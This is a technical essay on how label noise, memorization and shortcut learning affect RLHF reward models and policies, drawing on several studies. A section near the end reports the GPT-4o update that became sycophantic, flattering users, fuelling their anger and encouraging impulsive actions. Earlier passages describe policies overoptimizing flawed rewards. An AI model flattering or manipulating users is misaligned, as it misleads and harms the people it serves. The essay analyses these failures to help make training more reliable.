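To prove this, Zhu and colleagues let each of $n$ comparisons involve options 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. Options 1 and 3 are compared exactly once with a probability of about 37%, and the label then favors option 3 with a probability of 27%, so both happen just under 10% of the time. When they do, the fitted margin of option 1 over option 3 is minus infinity, so a new label that favors option 1 has an infinite loss.

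The loss is also unbounded when the single label favors option 1. An infinite margin predicts that annotators will always choose option 1, but 27% of them won't. A margin in the wrong direction matters more for the policy. A corollary shows that, with probability at least 0.09, a policy that maximizes the fitted score picks an option with a true reward of 0.

The theorem is compatible with the standard statistical result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting the scores by minimizing this loss recovers the true rewards as the data grow. This property, known as consistency, requires the mix of comparisons to stay fixed. If one comparison in a thousand is between options 1 and 3, a million comparisons will include about a thousand of them, enough to estimate the margin well. In the theorem that share is $1/n$, so the expected number of comparisons between options 1 and 3 stays at one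 as the dataset grows.

Adding more labels to comparisons already in the dataset will therefore fix this kind of overfitting. But preference datasets usually grow by adding new answers that annotators compare only once, and labels on those may not fix it.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. In the example, the score for option 3 can move without affecting anything else, but a neural network computes every score from the same weights, so other pairs limit how far one label can move a score. A single bad margin also has little effect on the average loss. If $n$ is 1,000 and the margin between options 1 and 3 is −10, the expected loss rises by only about 0.007. The loss would rise noticeably only with many such pairs, which is plausible when most pairs have one label each.

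Zhu and colleagues also tested neural networks. They relabelled HH-RLHF using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, drawing each label at random from the model's Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels, which began to overfit after one or two epochs. The new labels differed from the gold model's preferences only through random noise, so random noise is enough to cause overfitting without any added human bias.

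"Iterative Data Smoothing: Mitigating Reward Overfitting and Overoptimization in RLHF" reports that when policies were optimized against the reward model checkpoints with the lowest evaluation loss, the true reward still started to fall after a few thousand steps, so choosing a good stopping point for the reward model did not prevent overoptimization. The paper's proposed remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, gradually replaces the labels with the reward model's own predicted probabilities.

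### How wrong labels stop holding the margin back

The damage from wrong labels depends on the reward model's capacity, meaning how much detail in the training data it can fit. Suppose one answer is plainly better in each of 100 training pairs, but 10 of the labels are flipped. If the model can't tell these pairs apart, it must give them all the same margin in favor of the better answer. As with the 70-to-30 split over the leaf answers, the opposing pulls balance when the prediction matches the labels, which happens here at a probability of 0.9 and a margin of about 2.2. At that point each flipped label pulls nine times as hard as each correct one, so the 10 flipped labels balance the 90 correct ones.

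A model with more capacity can tell the pairs apart by incidental details, such as a person's name in the prompt or an odd turn of phrase. Because the flipped labels produce such large gradients, using any detail that separates them from the rest lowers the training loss considerably. Once the model fits the flipped pairs individually, they no longer limit the margin on the other 90, which rises past 2.2. The table assumes that this margin stops at 5 and that the model gives new pairs of this kind the same margin.

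| | Cannot tell the pairs apart | Memorizes each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for the better answer, correct labels | 2.2 | 5 |
| Margin for the better answer, flipped labels | 2.2 | −5 |
| Training loss | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on new labels, 10% flipped | 90% | 90% |
| Loss on new labels, 10% flipped | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The memorizing model looks almost perfect in training. On new labels, its loss is more than 50% higher but its accuracy is unchanged. This may be what happened when Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs. Accuracy would also fall if the memorized details appeared in new pairs. For example, an odd phrase from a flipped pair might lower the score of a good answer that also used it.

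Memorizing a label lowers the training loss only if the model sees the pair again. Overfitting can therefore be expected to start in the second epoch. This also explains why Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit when answers were repeated within an epoch.

### What reward models memorize

To find out which pairs a reward model memorizes, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained many reward models on overlapping parts of the same dataset. For each pair they compared the reward models that had trained on it with those that had not. They call the difference counterfactual memorization:

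$$\text{average } \sigma(\text{margin}) \text{ if trained on the pair} \;-\; \text{average } \sigma(\text{margin}) \text{ if not}$$

Suppose reward models give the human's choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on a pair and 0.90 when trained without the pair. The difference is 0.05, so they would mostly have predicted the choice correctly without seeing the label. If the probability without the pair is 0.20, the difference is 0.75, and the correct prediction depends on having seen the label.

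They used 25 subsets of each dataset, with every pair present in 20 and absent from five. They assigned whole users to the subsets, so a reward model could not learn a person's taste from that person's other choices. The datasets were:

- PRISM, which has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users in 38 countries. Users rated responses from 1 to 100. In the first turn of a conversation the responses came from a pool of 21 language models, and in later turns from the model that had won.
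- The English part of Community Alignment, which has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users in India and the United States. Users picked the best of four responses, all from the same language model.

The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, here about 2% of the total. They trained for three passes through the data to encourage memorization. Validation results were best after the first pass, and accuracy then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss also dropped sharply each time the reward model began another pass through PRISM. This is good evidence for the one-pass rule, at least for small models.

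The reward models usually predicted most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, so these pairs did not need memorizing. To see what distinguished the others, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness, emotion and whether it refused the request. They added information about the users and the models, then trained a small network to predict how much the reward models memorized each pair. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. These associations may not be causal.

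#### Easy pairs

Reward models best fit the training pairs that had an obvious winner. On PRISM, the wider the gap between a user's two ratings, the better the reward models predicted the user's choice after training on it. When they had not trained on the choice, the size of the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that a good reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and memorize close or controversial ones. They think the loss encourages the opposite, because widening the margins on easy pairs is a safe way to lower it.

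The explanation is less well supported than the pattern. People found these pairs easy to judge, but on held-out data the PRISM reward models were only slightly more accurate on them than on other pairs. The researchers also included the rating gap in the PRISM loss, so training treated pairs with wide gaps differently.

The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include a rating gap. But the users gave no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the gap from cases where several people had judged the same responses. When those people disagree, their conflicting labels keep the margin small even in training. This could produce some of the difference between easy and contested pairs without any misallocation.

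#### Cues that stand in for quality

The reward models also learned cues that correlated with human choices in the training data but did not make an answer better. Researchers call this shortcut learning. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. Reward models favored the style of the models that users tended to prefer. They predicted poorly on unseen pairs in which a less popular model had won, and training on such a pair considerably improved their prediction for that pair.

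In the Community Alignment dataset, people with at most a secondary education stood out because reward models predicted their choices much worse when the training data excluded them. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the topics these users discussed or in their command of English. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which made up 13% of users, and the researchers treat the result as an artifact of how the dataset was assembled. But these users may also have wanted different things from a chatbot, in which case the reward models were failing to generalize to a real group of people.

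Changing annotators does not always matter this much. When Ouyang and colleagues held out groups of labellers from training, their reward models predicted the held-out labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. However, all the labellers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

Length had a similar effect to model identity. The reward models predicted unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex response had won, but had to memorize pairs where it had lost. They also generalized easily to preferences for responses that complied with a request, but had to memorize preferences for refusals.

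A separate analysis searched the language model's internal representations for features, without a prepared list. On PRISM, it found that the winning responses in the most memorized pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. It found little on Community Alignment, probably because one language model wrote all the responses, so they differed less.

Wang and colleagues' forum reward models gradually overcame a similar reliance on length, but they had millions of new pairs to learn from, and most of the models were much larger. A reward model trained on the same exceptions three times is less likely to learn a rule that covers them.

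A billion parameters is very small for a reward model today, so Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the work on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter version, using fewer training runs. The results correlated strongly with the originals. The larger model memorized slightly more and did not do much better on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues do not draw conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. They trained their models with LoRA, which earlier studies mostly found leads to less memorization than training all the weights, so reward models trained in full may memorize more. The estimates for individual pairs are also noisy, since each comes from only five reward models that had not trained on the pair.

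### When users want different things

A reward model that prefers long, thorough answers can do well on a test where most people prefer them too. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test in which the right style depends on the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task, which differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response has a prompt for which it is the best choice. In one item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a talk for teenagers at a safety workshop.

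Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best of them picked the intended response out of four on 49.27% of items, compared with 25% for random guessing. In comparisons between two responses, the highest accuracy was 69.97%.

Some of these reward models do far better when responses are judged by one general standard of quality. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2, which also has four responses to most prompts, and 49.2% on RMGAP. A related model built on Llama 3.1 scored higher on RewardBench 2 (84.1%) but lower on RMGAP (46.6%). So a developer who needs a reward model for varied users could choose the wrong one by relying on a general leaderboard.

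The low scores are weaker evidence that training on preference pairs made these reward models worse at recognizing different tastes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, scored 36.8% when asked to judge the four responses as a list, below all five conventional reward models in the main comparison, so training on comparisons may have helped, though not enough. Also, language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the correct answer is the response each prompt was designed for. The researchers checked a random 20% of the items by hand, but RMGAP doesn't measure what real users with these requests would choose.

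### Training against shortcuts

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce shortcut learning by giving less weight to training pairs where the reward model seemed to be relying on style. Before training, they used simple rules to make copies of the chosen answer with different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but the same content. For mathematics and code, the copies also had to preserve key elements such as numbers.

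During training, the current reward model scores the original and the altered copies against the same rejected answer. If the copies change the margin a lot, the pair's sensitivity $s$ is high. It is the average size of the change, plus a penalty for the share of copies that now lose to the rejected answer. The weight of the pair in the loss is then

$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

If removing bullet points and bold text from the chosen answer lowers its margin from 1.5 to 1.1, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its normal weight. A pair whose margin does not change keeps its full weight, even if the chosen answer is long and heavily formatted. A pair in which a short, plain answer won on content should also keep most of its weight, so the method may increase the influence of the exceptions that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorize.

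Liu and colleagues trained reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset, with and without the weights. The Hard part of the RM-Bench test covers cases where surface features are a poor guide to the better answer.

| Accuracy | 4B, standard | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, standard | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
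| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The gains are where one would expect them if DynaCF reduces reliance on style. RM-Bench compares two answers at a time, so guessing would get 50%. On the Hard part, the standard 4-billion-parameter model did worse than that, which suggests that style was misleading it, and DynaCF only brought it up to the level of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less on every overall score, and almost nothing on RewardBench 2.

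The weights raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench above the standard model's 69.0% only when Liu and colleagues kept recalculating them during training, and accuracy rose further the more often they did so. Calculating the weights only once gave 66.4% when done before training and 67.7% when done after a short warm-up. Their explanation is that a reward model develops its shortcuts during training, so an early measurement picks out the wrong pairs and throws away useful labels. This also casts doubt on filtering a dataset only once for suspicious-looking pairs.

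The formula may become less reliable in longer training runs because it uses the size of the change in the margin, and reward scores have no fixed scale. As margins widen during training, the same edit to the same answer can change the margin more. The method may then reduce a pair's weight because the reward model has become more confident, even if it relies no more on style than before.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the shortcut in place. They altered only the chosen answers, so they could miss cases where the reward model undervalues a rejected answer because of its style. They have not yet tested the method with reward models in interactive training, where a policy could find any remaining shortcuts.

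## When label noise averages out and when it accumulates

Label noise averages out as a dataset grows if the errors are independent and the flip rate stays constant. At a flip rate of 20%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to 200,000, but correct labels also increase a hundredfold, so chance has less influence on which answer is preferred overall. Random noise at a constant rate therefore increases the number of comparisons needed but doesn't prevent learning. The harm does grow with scale if the flip rate rises as data is added, if the errors consistently favor one kind of answer, or if the reward model memorizes individual wrong labels.

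### What random flips cost

Suppose that a share $P$ of annotators would choose answer A, and that a random error then flips each label with probability $e$. The share of labels favoring A becomes $P(1-e)+(1-P)e$, which rearranges to

$$\text{observed share} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,(P-\tfrac12)$$

Randomly flipping 25% of preference labels halves, on average, the margin by which the better answer's share of the labels exceeds 50%, and flipping 50% removes that margin. At any flip rate below 50%, the better answer still receives more than half of the labels on average.

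*ROPO* (2024) proves that the best-fitting DPO model learns the preference probabilities in the noisy labels, which are closer to 50% than the true ones. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the model's predicted probability for a pair that 90% of people would judge the same way falls to 66%, and its log-odds margin falls from 2.2 to about 0.66. More labels won't restore the margin unless the loss corrects for the flips.

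More labels do help to find the right order, and Fisher information measures how much each one contributes. For a single label, it is the squared rate at which the label's probability changes with the true margin, divided by the label's variance. Near a tie, both labels are about equally likely with or without flips, so the variance hardly changes. The rate of change shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, and squaring this gives the effective sample size:

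$$M_{\text{effective}} = (1-2e)^2 M$$

At a flip rate of 25%, 100,000 labels are worth about 25,000 clean ones.

| Flip rate | Worth of one label | Labels needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 15,625 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 27,778 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 62,500 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 250,000 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The factor is the same for a thousand comparisons as for a million, so noise at a constant rate doesn't accumulate.

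The formula overstates how much information noisy labels carry about pairs that are far from a tie. If 90% of people prefer A and 25% of labels are flipped, a label carries only about 11% as much information about the size of the margin as a clean one. The better answer is still easy to identify on such pairs. If everyone would agree without the errors, the majority of nine labels is right about 95% of the time at this flip rate.

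#### When another batch makes things worse

A developer buys 100,000 comparisons with 10% of the labels flipped, which are about as informative as 64,000 clean ones. The next 100,000 have 40% flipped, perhaps because the answers have become harder to tell apart. If training gives every label the same weight, the combined dataset behaves like 200,000 comparisons with 25% flipped, which are only as informative as 50,000 clean ones and so less informative than the first batch alone.

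In this example, the second batch does harm once its flip rate exceeds about 33%. With the best weights, proportional to each batch's $1-2e$, the two batches would be equivalent to 68,000 clean labels. The noisy batch contains information, but a developer has to know roughly how noisy it is to benefit from it.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the flip rate is known and suggests finding it in practice by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. By the paper's standard, the method succeeds if the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible average reward shrinks to zero as the number of noisy comparisons grows.

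#### A guarantee for early training

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a simplified language model trained by DPO or a related method. The model chooses between two possible one-token answers, and its internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are well separated, the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer stays under the same bound for every flip rate up to

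$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The bound itself is close to zero for tight clusters in a representation with thousands of dimensions.

The second term is the range of flip rates just below 50% that the guarantee does not cover. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million makes that range about eight times narrower. Loosening the clusters from $\gamma=1$ to $\gamma=0.1$ makes it seven times wider, and compensating would take more than 49 times as many comparisons. Random noise averages out much more slowly when the distinction to be learned from the labels is unclear. With small adjustments, the result also holds for errors that fall mainly on close pairs.

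The proof covers only the early part of training, while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li chose this period because developers often stop early to avoid overfitting. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a model that trains long enough to memorize the wrong labels.

### What 73% agreement implies

Developers rarely know the flip rate, but they can measure how often two people label the same pair the same way. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which implies a ceiling on a reward model's accuracy of between 73% and about 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over pairs.

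Assume that annotators draw their labels independently from the same preference probabilities. For each pair, let $p$ be the probability of the more popular choice, and let $d=p-\tfrac12$. Two annotators agree if both make the popular choice or both make the other one. Averaged over pairs,

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac12 + 2\,\overline{d^2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \overline{d}$$

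because the best possible reward model always predicts the popular choice. An agreement rate of 73% fixes the average of $d^2$ at 0.115, but leaves the average of $d$ open. It can't exceed $\sqrt{0.115}\approx0.34$, the value it takes when every pair is equally hard. And because $d$ never exceeds one half, its average can't be less than twice 0.115, or 0.23. Adding one half to each gives the two ceilings.

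The ceiling is 73% only if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Real datasets probably lie between the extremes. If annotators split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and about 67 to 33 on the other half, agreement is still 73%, but the ceiling is about 81%.

A third label on every pair would not narrow the range, because under these assumptions the chance that two annotators agree determines the chance that three do, which is 59.5% at both extremes. With four labels per pair, about 11% of the pairs would split two against two if every pair were equally hard, compared with about 20% if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin tosses. A developer could tell these two cases apart with a few hundred pairs.

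The calculation treats annotators as interchangeable. If each annotator has stable tastes, a reward model that is given each annotator's identity could exceed the ceiling. If annotators share a bias, they will agree more often and the calculated ceiling will rise, even though the labels are no better.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models are largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. But the percentages of peak accuracy retained with 30% of labels flipped are more mixed than this conclusion implies.

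| Training dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Llama2-7B lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. Size alone doesn't explain the loss, even if larger models can memorize more wrong labels, because Llama2-7B-chat is the same size and did much better on both. The chat model had already gone through RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have depended less on the labels. On the other two datasets, the four models are within about three points of each other. The results cover only three model sizes and have no error bars, so they don't establish whether larger models lose more or less accuracy.

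These results allow a rough test of the effective-sample-size formula. Flipping 30% of the labels should affect accuracy about as much as discarding 84% of them, even if the labels were already noisy, because the factors $1-2e$ multiply. When Shen and colleagues trained on fewer pairs, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of final accuracy, whereas SafeRLHF required at least half. Flipping 30% of the labels should therefore give about 95% of final accuracy on HH-RLHF and less on SafeRLHF. The SafeRLHF results fit, but all four models did worse than expected on HH-RLHF. This may be because noise does more harm on pairs where one response is clearly preferred, or because the models memorized some of the flipped labels.

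On the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, accuracy held until 40% of the labels were flipped. On reasoning and the harder chat questions, most of the reward models did so poorly even with the original labels that any damage from flipping labels didn't show.

As the flip rate increased, predictions moved towards 50% fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suggest that the original HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier. The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are also often very similar, which would produce predictions closer to 50% even without labelling errors.

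#### Why calibration error fell

Shen and colleagues found that calibration error fell when they flipped labels, probably because the original reward model was overconfident. Flipping labels pulls predictions towards 50%, which can correct overconfidence. Suppose a reward model trained on the original labels gives its preferred answer a 90% probability but is right only 72% of the time, so it is overconfident by 18 points. With 30% of the labels flipped, a prediction of 90% becomes 66%. If the model still orders 70% of the pairs correctly, it is now underconfident by 4 points.

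A well-calibrated model would have got worse. Its predictions of 72% would have fallen to 59%, leaving a gap of about 11 points. Developers therefore shouldn't expect noise to improve calibration in general.

### From noisy labels to the policy

Label noise can harm a policy more than reward-model accuracy would suggest. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of SafeRLHF and tested the resulting policies on clean data. Every training method it compared got worse as the flip rate rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive. The paper's own method did best, but the baselines may have been tuned less carefully.

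Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) show the relation between noise and policy quality more clearly in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from a 770-million-parameter starting policy and grouped them into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model determined the correct labels. They corrupted these labels at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the policy on them with DPO, and had the gold model compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. They tested summaries of Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

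Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate over the starting policy by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half of the comparisons, which helps explain why developers get useful results from very noisy data.

If noise reduces the effective number of labels, and quality grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ in the number of labels $M$, as in Aouad and colleagues' scaling curve, then quality should fall slowly at first and steeply later as the flip rate rises. Starting from 100,000 labels, going from no flips to 30% lowers this term from 3.39 to 3.11. Going from 40% to 45% lowers it by nearly as much, from 2.88 to 2.63. A large dataset can lose many effective labels with little loss of quality, so noise does little damage until the flip rate gets close to 50%.

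With completely random labels, the trained policy won less than half of its comparisons with the starting policy. The effects of random labels should cancel out on average, but a finite set of them still pushes the policy in some accidental direction, and a random change to a trained model tends to make it worse. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor a higher dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step) generally reduced the damage from noise, and some of these settings made the policy worse.

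Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared three kinds of noise:

- Random flips, which hit every pair with the same probability.
- Labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, where most errors fall on close pairs.
- Labels from a gold model whose score for each answer has an independent random error.

The three types of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, and the researchers infer that the rate matters and the type doesn't. That may be true of these three types, but all of them produce errors unrelated to the content of the answers. The experiment didn't test a bias like a preference for longer answers, so it doesn't establish that such a bias would do no more harm than random flips.

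### What published noise rates measure

According to Gao, Alon and Metzler, 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. They drew this range from earlier work, including rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on a chatbot benchmark and 21% to 37% for reward models on several datasets.

Many of these figures count how often a model disagrees with a human label, so they include the labeler's errors and taste. If two labelers agree on 73% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would disagree with individual labels on 16% to 27% of them. For summaries of Reddit posts, the published disagreement rate for reward models is 21% to 27%, and disagreement among labelers could in principle account for all of it.

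Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give estimates that differ enormously between datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
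| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimates are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that detects labels inconsistent with a classifier's predictions. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and the tool can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual but sincere preference, or from a correct label that the classifier predicts incorrectly.

How Pan and colleagues prepared the labels may explain much of the difference between datasets. They train reward models on single answers, each labelled good or bad. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings for individual answers, which the researchers split into high and low. HH-RLHF only records which of two answers won. The researchers used 321,600 samples from it, about twice its 161,000 training pairs, so they probably labelled each winner good and each loser bad. A good answer that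 lost to a better one would then count as bad, even though an accurate classifier scoring it alone would label it good. In that case, the 39% is a poor measure of how often annotators chose the wrong answer.

The low figure for HelpSteer isn't strong evidence of clean labels either. If the test labels are binary, the test errors Pan and colleagues report imply that about 90% of them are the same. A classifier that ignored the text and always predicted the majority label would disagree with only about 10% of the labels.

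Other estimates for HH-RLHF are well below 39%. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite work in which AI judges disagreed with the dataset's human labels on about 28% to 30% of pairs, and Im and Li mention studies that found more than 25% noise. These estimates don't separate error from taste any better than the 39% figure does. That would require several people to label the same pairs and experts to examine the disputed ones.

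Pan and colleagues' method for removing noise assumes that similar samples should have similar labels. It would therefore treat the preferences of a minority of users with different tastes as noise, and an error that most annotators make as agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern.

#### When most labels contradict the task

It is hardest to call a label wrong in a robotics example in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). People compared short recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. Their preferences contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Yang and colleagues describe these labels as exceptionally noisy and say this limited their method's performance.

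If these were random flips, a 60% rate would make $1-2e$ negative, and the labels would train the robot to do the opposite of the task. Yet policies trained with these labels scored 70.2 and 89.0. One competing method scored 76.3 and 75.1, and another scored only 4.5 and 14.4. When the researchers artificially flipped labels in a different task, moving a simulated four-legged robot, every method they compared performed worse as the rate approached 50%.

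The people may have judged something useful that the programmed reward doesn't capture over a short recording, such as whether the hand looked in control of the pen. Alternatively, the policies may have learned little from the preferences. Training for the pen task included a term for imitating the recorded actions, which could produce good behavior whatever the labels were. Training the same method on random labels would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report doing this for the pen task.

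### Errors that lean the same way

More labels make a reward model more certain of whatever the labels have in common, including shared mistakes. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, but each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one. The majority of nine labels picks the right answer about 27% of the time. With 101 labels, the chance falls to about 2%, and with a thousand it is close to zero.

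The overall flip rate can hide such a problem. If pairs of this kind make up a tenth of a dataset, and 10% of the labels on all other pairs are wrong at random, the overall flip rate is 15%. A reward model with enough data could learn to order every pair correctly if that 15% were spread evenly. With the errors concentrated, it will order a tenth of the pairs incorrectly, and more data of the same kind will reinforce those errors.

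Random and systematic error add up in a simple way. If a learner knows the random flip rate and estimates the margin of a nearly tied pair from $M$ labels, its squared error is roughly

$$b^2 + \frac{4}{(1-2e)^2 M}$$

where $b$ is how far the systematic error shifts the margin. With 25% flips and a shift of 0.3, the typical error is about 0.5 with 100 labels and 0.30 with 10,000. The second term has almost vanished by then, and even a million labels would leave the error at 0.3. At small scale, a developer might reasonably worry most about random noise, but at large scale the systematic part is nearly all that remains.

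#### A chatbot that agreed too much

Systematic bias in user feedback seems to have helped make an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the effects, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

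OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the combination of reward signals used in training. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, and believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

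A useful signal could push a policy towards the wrong behaviour if it has too much weight in the total reward. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one 3 points ahead. If the ratings have 20% of the weight and the primary reward has 80%, the candid answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. With the ratings at 30%, it scores 0.2 points lower, and reinforcement learning starts to push the policy towards flattery. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would measure more precisely how much users like being flattered.

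OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, but no evaluation that could block a release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. These tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

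The case is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company published neither the reward signals' weights nor a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so the ratings' contribution to the problem is unknown.

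## Why better models make comparisons harder to label

As a language model improves, people find it harder to choose between two of its answers. Sometimes both answers are good and nearly equal in value, so a wrong label does little harm. At other times one is much worse in a way the annotator doesn't notice, and a wrong label trains the reward model to prefer it. Annotators may split almost evenly in both cases, so a developer can't tell from a falling agreement rate which is happening. In either case, the share of wrong labels can rise as a dataset grows, even if the annotators are as careful as before.

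### Near ties

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time if its true reward is 2 points higher, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.2 points higher. A majority vote of three labels is right about 96% of the time with the larger gap, but it would take about 270 labels to reach 95% with the smaller one. Those extra labels would rarely be worth buying, because the worse answer's reward is only 0.2 points lower. The disagreement also doesn't distort the reward model, because the small margin it produces is correct.

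Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* recorded which answer they preferred and how strongly. Over the 14 weekly batches, the share of choices rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while "significantly better" became rarer. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the chat models that wrote the answers. Harder prompts and newly recruited annotators may also have contributed.

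The evaluation of the finished Llama 2 chat models is cleaner evidence because it doesn't compare early batches with late ones. Three annotators judged each pair of answers, one from a Llama 2 chat model and one from a competitor. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. It was lower when the two models were about equally good and higher when one was clearly better.

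Reward models are also less accurate on close pairs. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety reward model was 94.3% accurate when the annotator had rated one answer "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for the closest pairs. Average accuracy can therefore fall just because the test set contains more close pairs. If each category made up a quarter of the test pairs, this model's average would be about 73%. If the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order, its average would be about 67%, even though its accuracy in each category would be unchanged.

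In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward models on only those pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: sophisticated answers may take more skill to tell apart, the training data contained few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Only the third reason concerns near ties. A more capable reward model might overcome the first problem, and more comparisons between strong answers the second. Declared ties can't explain the drop, because the dataset excluded every pair on which the crowdworker chose the weakest preference.

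Bai and colleagues conclude that further training should bring diminishing returns once a policy's answers score highly enough.

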